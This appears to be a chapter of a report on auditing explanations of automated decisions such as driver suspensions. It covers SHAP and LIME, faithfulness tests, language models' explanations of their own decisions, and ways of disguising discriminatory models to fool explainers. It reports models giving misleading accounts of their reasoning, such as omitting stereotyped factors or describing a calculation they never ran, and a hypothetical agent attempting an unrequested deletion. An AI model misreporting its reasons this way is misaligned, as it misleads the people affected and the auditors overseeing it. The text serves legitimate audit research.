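Some disagreement between SHAP and LIME is harmless, since they measure different things even on the driver rule. But a letter that gives "the main reasons" rarely mentions which method produced them. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the methods agree more, and treating explanations as one signal among several when checking a model. That would make letters more consistent, but the explanations could still be unfaithful, because two methods can make the same mistake.

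Bilodeau and colleagues studied attribution methods, such as SHAP, that are both complete and linear. Complete means that the attributions add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output. Linear means that when features don't interact, each gets the attribution it would get on its own. They proved that for moderately flexible models, such as most neural networks, no way of using these attributions alone to predict whether changing a feature would change the output is guaranteed to beat random guessing.

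Attributions such as Shapley values depend on how the model behaves at the baseline, which may be far from the person's actual values. Suppose a flexible model gives the driver a score of 0.75 at the actual cancellation level of 0.9, 0.75 at the peer average of 0.5, but only 0.55 at 0.7. With the other signals fixed at their baselines, the Shapley value for cancellations is zero, even though a moderate reduction to 0.7 would have saved the account.

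A single reset to 0.5 would miss this as well. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times at different values, which amounts to a more thorough reset test. For one signal, they give the chance of detecting a real effect as at least

1 − (1 − 2ε / Lδ)ⁿ,

where n is the number of runs, ε the smallest effect that counts, δ the range of values tried, and L the steepest slope the model can have. With ε at 0.01, δ at 0.05 and L at 1, five runs give 92 per cent. The number of runs grows exponentially when several signals change together, and for ten features they estimate about 20,000.

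The theorem concerns the worst case, so attributions could be more reliable on real models. To check, the researchers trained neural networks on eight standard datasets and used attributions to predict which features the output was sensitive to and whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and simpler methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images.

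Since 2023, Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva have made a different objection, using models small enough that anyone can check the answer. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) reviews this work. One of their examples can be restated as a model that scores a driver's risk from whether the driver passed a photo check and whether the driver has complaints. Drivers who failed the photo check get a risk of 1, with or without complaints. Drivers who passed get 1.5 with complaints and −0.5 without.

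For a driver who failed the check and has complaints, the risk is 1 because of the failed check, and the complaints make no difference. If all four kinds of driver are equally common, the average risk is 0.75 overall, 1 among those who failed the check, and 1.25 among those with complaints. The check therefore raises the average by 0.25 when it is considered first and lowers it by 0.25 when it is considered second, so its SHAP value is 0, while complaints get 0.25. The reset test correctly identifies the check as the cause, because removing the complaints leaves the risk at 1, while changing the check to a pass moves it to 1.5.

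Létoffé and colleagues define a score as "misleading" if it is non-zero for a feature that belongs to no minimal sufficient set, or zero for a feature that belongs to one. A defender of SHAP could fairly reply that the label follows from this definition, and that the values correctly describe averages over all drivers. But a driver who asks why the platform suspended them isn't asking about averages, and a letter based on these values would give complaints as the only reason.

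Létoffé and colleagues keep the Shapley formula but apply it to a different quantity. They give a set of features a value of 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 if it doesn't, so the failed check gets 1 and complaints get 0. They compared the resulting rankings with SHAP's on 11 datasets and reported "essentially no correlation", but their figures are more mixed. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, average agreement ranged from 0 for images of handwritten digits to 0.84 for a small dataset about irises.

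Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if, by ruling out some models, it leaves a simpler set that could have produced the decision. SHAP explanations of decision trees are not informative in this sense if the tree can be any size, but they are if the reader also knows that the tree is shallow. An organisation could therefore make its explanations more useful by disclosing how simple its model is, or by showing that the same explanation holds for similar people. An assessor with access to the system can rule out more models by running more tests, which a driver with only a letter can't do.

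The essay *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* defends everyday use of these methods. It argues that examples of failure don't show that a method does more harm than good. It also reports that different methods usually gave a coherent picture in practice, but acknowledges that this evidence is anecdotal. How often the methods fail seems to depend heavily on the data. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) tested SHAP and LIME on groups of models and found faithfulness violations in 6 per cent of cases for both methods on housing data, compared with 26 per cent for SHAP and 20 per cent for LIME on wine quality data.

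There is less evidence about AI agents. In *Explain Decisions, Not Just Predictions! An Evaluation Of AI Agent Transparency*, Heinrich, Keshavarzi and Arslan (2026) evaluated explanations of agents trained by trial and error. They also found faithfulness problems in explanations presented as causal.

These findings don't rule out using attributions to choose which signals to reset in step 4. A poor shortlist may cause an assessor to miss an omission, but it can't make a spurious reason pass. Using attributions as proof that a reason is faithful is much harder to defend.

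### Measures of faithfulness can disagree too

Researchers often score explanations with an automatic measure instead of testing each reason. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare three such measures:

- **Sufficiency** is the fall in the model's output when only the named signals remain. A small fall is good.
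- **Comprehensiveness** is the fall when the named signals are removed. A large fall is good.
- **Infidelity** is the average squared error when the attributions are used to predict how the output responds to changes. A small error is good.

Suppose a model gives a driver a 0.95 probability of suspension, and one explanation cites cancellations while another cites mismatch. The table shows the suspension probability when only some signals keep their actual values.

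| Signals kept | Probability |
|---|---|
| Cancellations | 0.60 |
| Mismatch | 0.30 |
| Cancellations and complaints | 0.70 |
| Mismatch and complaints | 0.90 |

Cancellations are the better explanation by sufficiency, because keeping only cancellations lowers the probability by 0.35, while keeping only mismatch lowers it by 0.65. Mismatch is better by comprehensiveness, because removing it lowers the probability by 0.25, while removing cancellations lowers it by only 0.05. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of the three measures can conflict in this way.

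Infidelity is computed as if every attribution were a slope. On the original driver rule, lowering cancellations by 0.4 lowers the score by 0.20. LIME's coefficient of 0.5 predicts this exactly, while the Shapley value of 0.20, treated as a slope, predicts a fall of 0.08. The Shapley value does worse on this test because it measures a signal's contribution to the score relative to a baseline, not its slope.

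Another common measure checks whether the attributions add up to the difference between the actual and baseline outputs. Sarpong and Commey point out that methods designed to produce attributions with this sum pass trivially. The driver's attributions of 0.20, 0.12 and 0 add up to 0.32, but giving all 0.32 to complaints would also pass.

Faithfulness measures can give conflicting results for written explanations as well as numerical attributions. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two such measures to explanations that four language models wrote for a set of test questions. In 48 per cent of cases on average, one measure passed an explanation that the other failed.

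Shanklin and colleagues argue that an evaluator has to justify the choice of measure by what the explanation claims and what it is for. This seems right, and it makes the choice easier for governance decisions. A driver who reads "because you cancelled too many trips" will probably assume that fewer cancellations would have saved the account, so the assessor should remove that signal and check whether the outcome changes. A message such as "any driver who fails the photo check is suspended" claims that a failed check is sufficient for suspension, so the assessor should keep the failed check and vary everything else.

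### When a simple rule makes the test exact

If a decision procedure is simple enough, an assessor can calculate the result of every possible reset instead of sampling a few. This works for short checklists, small decision trees and weighted sums with a threshold, provided that the procedure isn't random and the record includes every input.

For the driver rule, the whole reset test reduces to one comparison. The driver's score is 0.15 over the limit. Resetting a signal prevents the suspension if

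weight × (actual value − baseline) > 0.15.

With peer averages, the left-hand side is 0.20 for cancellations, 0.12 for mismatch and 0 for complaints, so only cancellations exceed the margin of 0.15 and pass. Because the score is a weighted sum, these are also its Shapley values, so SHAP and the reset test use the same numbers. An explanation that gave these numbers and the margin would let a driver check the reasons without running any software.

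In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin called for an end to post hoc explanations, which she described as "misleading and often wrong", according to Günther and colleagues. Her argument for models that people can understand directly is strong for decisions like the driver's, which depend on a handful of signals. If a platform can write its policy as a short rule, a more complex model would have to be considerably better to justify making the reasons for its decisions much harder to test.

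Krishna and colleagues give the usual counterargument, that complex models such as deep neural networks are often more accurate. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, shares Rudin's criticisms but argues that in many fields organisations no longer have the choice, because a decision tree can't replace a language model. Leonelli proposes putting a Bayesian network, an explicit map of how facts affect one another's probabilities, between the language model and the decision. The language model would extract facts such as an applicant's income and residency from a document, and the network would do the reasoning.

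Governance software can divide the work the same way with an even simpler rule. A platform could have a language model classify passengers' complaints and then apply a weighted sum to the results. The test would be exact for the weighted sum, but not for the classification. If the model misclassified a joke as a threat, a replay would correctly identify the complaint as the cause of the suspension without revealing the mistake. Leonelli acknowledges that turning language into well-defined facts is still the most uncertain part of the proposal.

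## Explanations given by language models of their own decisions

A platform could also replace the weighted sum with a language model that makes the whole decision. For example, the model might receive a driver's trip log, ratings and complaints, along with a written policy, and have to reply "suspend", "warn" or "no action" and give its reasons. A model could moderate posts, sort cases by urgency or review an AI agent's next action in the same way. The model's reasons are a self-explanation, and there are no attribution scores to check them against.

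### Why there is no formula to compare with

A language model calculates its answer from billions of fixed numbers, and no single one is the weight given to a factor such as cancellations. The written policy doesn't show exactly how the model decided either, because the model may apply it loosely or overlook a clause. Asking the model doesn't reliably show what drove its decision. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that a model writes its explanation by the same process as its answer, without any separate information about how it produced that answer.

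The same file can also lead to different decisions. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so one run may end in a suspension and the next in a warning. Developers can turn this randomness off. Rastogi (2026) did so in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* and asked small open models the same 1,264 questions again. Every answer stayed the same. But Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which identical inputs still produced different outputs, and they warn that an edit as small as removing a comma can change an answer.

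An assessor therefore has to compare rates instead of single replays. Suppose the model suspends the driver in 35 of 50 runs, but in only 15 of 50 once the assessor resets cancellations to the peer average. The rate has fallen from 70 to 30 per cent, with a standard error of

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 50 + 0.3 × 0.7 / 50) ≈ 0.09,

so chance is an unlikely explanation. With only 5 runs of each version the standard error would be 0.29, and a fall of 40 points could easily be luck. Luck also played a part in the original decision, since the driver would have kept the account in 30 per cent of runs.

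Asking a model for reasons can change its decision. Reasons it writes before deciding become part of its input for the decision, while reasons it writes afterward cannot affect the outcome. A replay of the decision should therefore use the original prompt, with the request for reasons in the same place.

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that tests based on deleting or altering input don't suit language models. A model may fall back on general knowledge when the evidence is gone, and some models continue to label a review as positive or negative after researchers have removed every word that expresses a feeling. This is a good reason to interpret such tests carefully, but it does little to show that the explanation is faithful. If a model cites a driver's cancellations as the reason for a suspension but would have suspended the driver just as often without them, the driver needs to know that,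 whatever the model relied on instead.

### Inserting a cue

The oldest of the main tests adds something to the file that should be irrelevant and checks whether the explanation mentions it. For the suspension model, the steps might be:

1. Run the model on 200 drivers' files and record its decisions.
2. Add a note to each file: "The shift manager thinks this driver should go."
3. Run the model again and pick out the drivers whose outcome changed to suspension.
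4. Count how many of their explanations mention the note.

Suppose 40 outcomes change with the note present, and 6 of their explanations mention the manager. The other 34 can't all be counted as omissions, because some outcomes would have changed anyway. If 10 outcomes change in a repeat without the note, the note probably accounts for about 30 of the 40. Even if all 6 mentions are among those 30, about four in five of the 30 explanations left out something that affected the decision.

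*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023), was one of the first studies of this problem. Some of its questions asked a model to choose between two people in an ambiguous situation, with weak evidence that could support either choice. According to *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026), the models often chose based on a stereotype and then used the weak evidence to justify the choice, without mentioning the stereotyped characteristic.

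When a model writes its reasons before deciding, researchers can also alter those reasons and see whether the answer changes. Tamera Lanham and colleagues did this in 2023 and, according to *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, found that faithfulness varied by task and often declined in larger models.

Cue tests have become less informative as models have improved. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that newer models increasingly ignore the cues, which leaves few changed answers to examine. A model that ignores a cue such as the manager's note may still misstate its reasons for an ordinary suspension.

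### Changing one concept at a time

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) compares how much each part of a file affects a model's answer with how often the model's explanations cite it. In the paper's opening example, GPT-3.5 chose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job, and picked the woman in 74 per cent of 100 runs. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it picked the older candidate, now a woman, in 70 per cent. The explanations cited age, skills and character, but never gender.

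To apply the test more widely, a second language model lists the concepts in each question, such as age or occupation, and rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed. The model under test answers each version 50 times. The effect of a change is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two sets of answers,

Σ P′(y) ln(P′(y) / P(y)),

where P(y) is the share of runs that gave answer y to the original question and P′(y) is the share after the change. If a concept has several alternative values, the researchers average over them.

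Suppose the platform's model suspends a driver in 80 per cent of runs and issues a warning in the rest. The table shows what happens when an assessor changes one part of the file.

| Part of the file changed | Suspended after the change | Effect | Explanations that cite it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home district | 40% | 0.38 | 0% |
| Cancellations | 50% | 0.22 | 100% |
| Complaints | 78% | 0.001 | 90% |

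For the home district, the effect is 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.2) = 0.38. Matton and colleagues define faithfulness as the correlation between the last two columns, which here is −0.76. The explanations are right about cancellations, but they leave out the home district, which had the largest effect, and cite complaints, which had almost none. The rows are more useful to an assessor than the correlation because they show which part of the explanation is wrong.

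On 30 questions about social stereotypes, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. With so few questions, the margins of error overlap heavily, so the ranking means little. The individual cases are more informative. One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asked which was incompetent. GPT-4o declined to choose, explaining that the situation was ambiguous. Without the information about wealth, it often chose the man asking for help. That information had evidently made it more cautious, but its explanations never mentioned wealth.

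Scores were lower on 30 medical questions, at 0.30 to 0.50. In one question, about a young woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's explanations almost always cited her vital signs (effect 0.07) and her refusal of treatment (0.10). They never mentioned her mental state on arrival, which had the largest effect, at 0.32.

These models are old, but the test still works on newer ones. The test's main weakness is that changing one concept can create an impossible case. When Mayne and colleagues applied the method to other data, it produced a cancer patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause after 40. The assessor may therefore have to change related facts together, as with cancellation and completion rates.

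### Reasons given by models that judge and reject

An operator who uses a language model to screen requests may want a risk score and the main factors behind it. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested such explanations on eight set-ups of Claude, GPT and Gemini models. They wrote 100 prompts that each combined an ordinary request with three or four risky passages, such as a request for illegal advice or an attempt to extract data. The model rated each prompt's risk from 1 to 5 and named three factors as the main influences on its rating.

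The researchers then removed one passage at a time and ran each version three times. A passage's necessity score is the share of runs in which its removal changed the rating. For its sufficiency score, they left the passage in, removed the other risky ones, and counted how often the rating stayed the same.

Jailbreak attempts (efforts to get a model to break its safety rules) appeared in the models' explanations more often than any other factor, but harmful requests and requests for illegal advice had more effect on the ratings. An operator relying on the explanations could therefore misjudge which kinds of risk drove the ratings.

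In 26 per cent of responses, an uncited passage had a higher necessity score than at least one of the cited factors. For a second task, matching clients with financial advisers, the figure was 58 per cent. The difference is partly due to the design. A client's profile had 18 features, 15 of which had to go uncited, while a prompt in the risk-rating task had at most four risky passages. More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 choose which factors to cite. As its reasoning effort rose from none to high, the share of responses that left out a more sufficient factor fell from 25 to 3 per cent for risk ratings and from 76 to 40 per cent for advisers.

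Necessity scores have the same weakness as the but-for test. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) points out that when several factors are each enough on their own to produce the decision, all of them score zero.

Reviewers also reject cases because something is missing from the file. A model might turn down a driver's appeal "because it includes no evidence of a phone fault". An assessor can test this explanation by adding such evidence and asking again. Rastogi tried the equivalent on small open models. The models chose between candidate answers to factual questions, then explained what was missing from the profile of an answer they had rejected. In about 32 per cent of specific complaints, the "missing" fact was already in the profile. An assessor can catch these errors just by comparing the explanation with the text.

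When the fact was missing, Rastogi added a sentence that supplied it. In one of three experiments, the cases in which only this sentence changed the model's choice outnumbered those in which only an irrelevant sentence did by about 3.6 to 1. The other two experiments found no clear difference. In the strongest result, an irrelevant sentence changed more choices when Rastogi added it to the profile that the model's explanation had criticized than to one it hadn't mentioned. An assessor who adds evidence to an appeal should therefore also try adding an irrelevant page of the same length.

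### Predicting what the model will do next

If a driver reads "we suspended you because of your cancellations", the driver should be able to predict what would happen to a similar driver who cancels less. Mayne and colleagues built their test on this idea:

1. A model answers a question about one case and explains its answer.
2. A second model, the predictor, sees the case, the answer and a slightly different case, and predicts the first model's answer to the new case.
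3. The predictor tries again, this time with the explanation.
4. The first model answers the new case, which shows whether each prediction was right.

The study covered 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, and used five models as predictors. The 7,000 pairs of cases came from seven datasets, on heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, employees leaving their jobs, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. Except in the dilemmas, each original case was paired with a real record that differed from it in one or two features, which avoided impossible combinations of features.

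The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanations achieved:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

For GPT-5.2 this is (0.8205 − 0.725) / (1 − 0.725) = 0.347, or 34.7 per cent. The table gives results for some of the models as percentages.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Share of possible gain | Highly misleading |
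|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7 | 69.5 | 11.0 | 15.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0 | 81.1 | 34.9 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 34.7 | 7.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 28.4 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6 | 82.4 | 30.8 | 5.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6 | 79.7 | 28.4 | 7.8 |

Every model's explanations improved the predictions, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. Very small models gave the worst explanations, but quality showed no clear trend with size among the commercial models. Extra reasoning made little difference. The short explanations written for users helped the predictors more than the models' long reasoning notes did.

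Results varied widely by subject. Explanations achieved 42.8 per cent of the possible gain on diabetes but only 6 per cent on the moral dilemmas, where some models' explanations made predictions worse. Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4 per cent on the dilemmas. A platform can't assume that a model that explains one kind of decision well will explain another well.

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors got the new case wrong after reading it. This happened in roughly 5 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the model. The definition doesn't require the predictors to have been right before they read the explanation, so some of these cases may have been hard to predict anyway.

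The researchers describe two main ways an explanation can fail. One is spurious attribution, which means citing a factor that didn't influence the decision. In one dilemma, a car could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve. It had chosen the men's deaths both times, so its decision was not based on the principle.

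A critical omission leaves out a factor that influenced the decision. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted a person's income without mentioning race or marital status, but its prediction changed when the researchers altered them. The two errors correspond to the spurious and incomplete explanations that a reset test detects, and they can occur together, as they did in the dilemma. Mayne and colleagues give examples of each but don't report how common each is.

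Some explanations can't be judged from a single altered case. For example, GPT-5.2 explained one choice between equal outcomes as arbitrary. To check this, an assessor would have to run the same dilemma many times and see whether the choice varied.

Randomness accounts for only part of the shortfall. Qwen 3 32B did not always give its most likely answer, so even a predictor that always chose that answer would have achieved only 77.8 per cent of the possible gain. The explanations achieved 35.6 per cent. They could at least have included a statement that the answer was uncertain, but Mayne and colleagues report that they never saw an explanation mention this kind of inconsistency.

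### Self-knowledge or a good guess

An explanation might help a predictor without containing any inside information. The predictors tended to expect the answer to change when it didn't. GPT-5 mini, for example, made this mistake in 21 per cent of cases without an explanation and 13 per cent with one. Any text that made the original answer sound well founded might have produced some of this reduction.

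Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The GPT-5 models' explanations of their own decisions achieved 35.9 per cent of the possible gain, and the substitutes achieved 31.7 per cent. The gap was between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points in all five families.

The gap is evidence that models have some knowledge of their own decisions that an outsider lacks. It also appeared in the Gemma models, which don't write hidden reasoning notes, so access to such notes can't fully account for it. But the substitute explanations, written by another model that knew only the case and the answer, provided about nine tenths of the benefit.

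The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made a similar comparison with people in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). Shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but nobody gave its position as a reason. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their choices using common beliefs about what influences choices, so an observer can guess the explanation without having been there.

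Critics thought this went too far. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 that researchers should ask when people can report their reasons accurately, not whether they can. In 1980 Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people report well on what they are attending to during a task, and less well on causes they have to infer afterwards. Human and machine reports may fail for different reasons, but comparing a report with an outsider's guess is a good test of both.

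### Describing a procedure that never ran

In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) reached a much less favourable conclusion. Entity resolution means deciding whether two records describe the same thing, for example whether two driver accounts belong to one person. Three models made such decisions on ten datasets, scored the importance of each field, and proposed a change to the records that would reverse the decision.

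After 20 decisions by each model, the researchers asked the model how it had calculated the scores. ChatGPT-5 usually said it had run LIME and gave the formula for weighting the altered copies. In several answers, though, it said that the numbers were "illustrative placeholders" or came from a rule of thumb, so it had apparently described a well-known method without carrying it out. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described a heuristic similar to LIME and said it had not run the full method. Llama 3.1 8B's account changed from one record to the next.

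The scores were also unreliable. The same model often ranked the fields differently when given different prompts. The models' proposed changes to whole fields reversed the decision in 63 to 81 per cent of cases on average, compared with 82 to 100 per cent for methods that test the model from outside. The outside methods had an advantage in this comparison because they query the model repeatedly to search for a change that works. But they were also better at identifying the fields whose removal most reduced the model's accuracy.

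Mayne and colleagues' results are compatible with these, because the two studies set different standards. Mayne and colleagues tested whether an explanation was better than none, while Teofili and colleagues compared explanations with methods that run the model many times. An explanation that achieves a third of the possible gain passes the first test and may well fail the second. The models also had to report different things. To write "short employment made me expect this person to leave", a model needs only a rough idea of what affects its answers. To score the importance of every field, it needs much more precise knowledge, and it can correctly report the formula it used only if it did a calculation.

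Someone reviewing a decision about a driver could treat "because of your cancellations" as a reason worth testing. To confirm a claim such as "I compared your record with 500 similar drivers", the reviewer needs a log showing that the comparison ran.

Self-explanations can also reduce the computation that other tests need. Teofili and colleagues asked each model for its reasons under three prompts, kept the fields it named most often, and ran the outside methods on those alone. The results were nearly as good as those of a full search, and the models processed a tenth to a hundredth as much text. Like attribution scores, the model's reasons work well as a shortlist of fields for a reset test.

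A model's explanation of its own decision can be as good as one produced by an outside method. *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in text classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) asked four models to find signs of forced labour in news articles and to classify film reviews, then to pick out the words that supported each answer. The models' choices matched those of human readers more closely than an attribution method's did. Hiding the words chosen by the models, the humans or the attribution method had broadly similar effects on the models' confidence. The earlier *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) found that faithfulness depended on the model, the task and the type of explanation.

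However, Brandl and Eberle asked for reasons only when a model had answered correctly. This may matter a great deal, because Teofili and colleagues found that with two of the three prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6's importance scores were far less faithful when its decision was wrong. Adding ten worked examples to the prompt removed most of this difference, and the other two models showed almost no difference. People mostly contest decisions they believe are wrong, so an assessor should check explanations of known errors separately.

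### Explaining a sequence of actions

An AI agent may take dozens of steps before it does anything that needs explaining. Suppose an agent has to correct a customer's address, and at step 3 it confuses two customers with the same surname. It works smoothly on the wrong record until step 12, when it tries to delete what looks like a duplicate. A reviewing model blocks the deletion because the task doesn't involve deleting anything. That reason may faithfully explain the block, but it doesn't explain why the agent tried to delete the record. If someone asks the agent, it will probably cite the apparent duplicate, because its latest notes describe one.

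An assessor can look for the earlier cause by restarting the agent several times from each saved point in the run and counting how often it attempts the deletion.

| Restarted after | Runs that attempt the deletion |
|---|---|
| Step 2 | 1 of 20 |
| Step 3 | 17 of 20 |
| Step 8 | 18 of 20 |
| Step 11 | 20 of 20 |

The jump shows that step 3 made the deletion likely. To confirm that the mistaken identity was responsible, the assessor can correct the customer's name at that step and restart again. These runs need a copy of the database so that the agent can't delete real records. The log can't replace the copy, because the agent may make requests that it didn't make the first time, and the log has no answers to those.

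In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) looked for common causes of failure in 50 runs of an airline customer-service agent. A language model read the log of each run, without knowing whether the agent had succeeded, and checked it for six kinds of fault. The clearest sign of failure was losing track of the state of the task, for example by working from an out-of-date restriction. The model found this fault in 53 per cent of failed runs and 19 per cent of successful ones. Agents succeeded in 37.5 per cent of runs with the fault and 73.5 per cent of runs without it.

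The sample is small, and the percentages imply 31 successes, but the paper reports 28 elsewhere. Task difficulty might also cause both the confusion and the failure. Still, the result fits the address example, in which a small early error spreads through steps that each look reasonable.

Chaduvula and colleagues also used SHAP to rank the six faults by how well they predicted failure. Departing from the user's intent ranked first and losing track ranked second. The ranking was sensible for the runs as a whole, but it couldn't show where a particular run went wrong. To find that, they recommend linking each reason the agent states to the action it then takes, the result, and the change in its record of the task. In the address example, those links would show the agent opening the wrong customer's record at step 3.

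*Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents* (Admoni, 2026) describes a system that summarises in ordinary language an agent's usual strategies and failures over many runs. Users strongly preferred these summaries to watching selected examples of the agent's behaviour, but Admoni acknowledges that summaries become harder to check as they become more abstract and fluent. An assessor can test "the agent never deletes a record without confirming the customer's name" by searching the logs for a counterexample, but "the agent is careful with customer data" is too vague for such a search.

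## Auditing explanations written by the organisation under audit

A wrong explanation may be deliberate, or it may be an accident caused by a software bug, a language model error or a badly chosen baseline. The organisation that suspends a driver or refuses a loan usually writes the explanation too, and it may later have to defend the decision in court. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, call this situation adversarial because the two sides want different things, whereas developers debugging their own model all want the right answer. A bank that expects a refused applicant to use its letter as evidence has good reason to send one that is hard to contest. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) adds other motives, such as avoiding blame and keeping away unwanted applicants.

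When a platform writes the explanations being audited, the auditor cannot assume that errors are equally likely whoever is checking. A platform with something to hide can take special care over the explanations and test queries that an auditor is likely to see.

### Picking a convenient reason

An organisation can mislead people without stating anything false by choosing which explanation to give. Bordt and colleagues, using an ordinary credit model, found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each applicant. A lender can also choose the attribution method, its settings, the comparison group and the model. In one of Bordt and colleagues' tests, two medical models agreed on 94 per cent of predictions, yet SHAP produced different reasons for a prediction they shared.

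*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) defines cherry-picking as reporting any counterfactual other than the one that ranks first under the organisation's own rule. In its example, a lender refuses a loan to a 30-year-old woman with an income of €25,000 and a temporary job. She would have got the loan if she had been a man and earned €3,000 more. She would also have got it if she had earned €1,000 more, had a permanent job and been a year older. If the lender's rule is to prefer the fewest changes, it should report the first counterfactual. If its rule is to prefer the smallest distance, with every feature scaled from 0 to 1, it should report the second, which has a distance of 1.025 compared with 1.044 for the first. Both rules are standard, so a lender that has already seen the candidate counterfactuals can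 announce whichever rule keeps sex out of the explanation.

Hinns and colleagues found that even an auditor with full access to the procedure often couldn't statistically distinguish cherry-picked explanations from others, because ordinary variation between counterfactuals was larger than the effect of the cherry-picking. They recommend fixing the procedure in advance instead of trying to detect abuse afterwards. This seems right, but an auditor who can't prove cherry-picking may still be able to prove discrimination. Rerunning the woman's application with her recorded sex changed, alone and together with income, would show whether sex mattered, whatever the letter said.

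### Hiding a discriminatory factor

Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019, *Fairwashing*) define fairwashing as creating the false impression that a model respects an ethical value such as equal treatment. They took a model that predicts whether people have high incomes and searched for short lists of rules that gave nearly the same answers but looked fairer. The model's rate of favourable predictions differed by 13 percentage points between men and women. The best rule list agreed with the model on 90.8 per cent of people but had a gap of 5.8 points. A company could show an auditor such a list as an explanation of how its model works.

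The same search worked for individual complaints. For each of 2,634 women with an unfavourable prediction, Aïvodji and colleagues found a rule list that gave her the same result and treated men and women in similar circumstances exactly equally.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, disguised the model itself by exploiting the unrealistic cases that LIME and SHAP create. Their models used only race or gender to make decisions about real people but switched to a harmless feature when the input looked artificial. LIME ranked the harmless feature as the top reason in every test case on two datasets and in 91 per cent of cases on a third. The disguise worked less well against SHAP. Race or gender was no longer the top reason in 84 to 100 per cent of cases when the models used one harmless feature, but in only 67 to 71 per cent when they used two. The models disguised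 against SHAP also made the same decisions as the original discriminatory models only 75 to 91 per cent of the time.

### Can an auditor detect it?

Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* that fairwashed explanations also worked for people outside the original group and for other models, so they expected fairwashing to be difficult to detect. Testing such an explanation on new cases may therefore reveal nothing unusual.

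In *Washing The Unwashable*, Shahin Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues replied that the disagreements follow a pattern. A rule list can look fairer than the model it supposedly explains only by approving too many people in one group or too few in the other. An auditor can therefore compare the rule list's errors between the two groups. The auditor needs the rule list, people's data and the decisions those people received, but not the original model. In their experiments, a company that knew about the test and tried to evade it could no longer get the apparent gap between groups below 10 percentage points.

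They also proved that some understatement is unavoidable. Suppose a lender approves 60 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women. A rule list written in good faith to explain those decisions is imperfect. In each group, it approves 90 per cent of the people the lender approved and 10 per cent of those the lender refused. It therefore approves 58 per cent of men and 42 per cent of women, which shrinks the gap from 20 points to 16. An auditor can't prove dishonesty just by showing that an explanation looks fairer than the model.

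*Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022) detects disguised models by looking for anomalies in how a model treats artificial inputs, but warns that occasional manipulation can be hard to spot. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) introduces an explanation method that resisted the attack, and *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) presents a quality measure that always scored the correct explanation above the manipulated ones. These results are encouraging, but they apply to a known attack. An organisation that invents a new attack, or merely chooses an explanation method that suits it, may still escape detection.

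### What each level of access allows

| Access | What an auditor can establish | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations only | Some cited facts are wrong, or some explanations contradict each other | Any false reason that fits the facts |
| Explanations and queries | How the system answering the queries treats chosen cases | Different treatment of real people |
| Decision records with replay | Whether a stated reason affected a particular past decision | False entries, and decisions missing from the records |
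| Model, code and training data | What the model does with any input, and whether the code contains a disguise | Why the organisation chose this model over similar ones |

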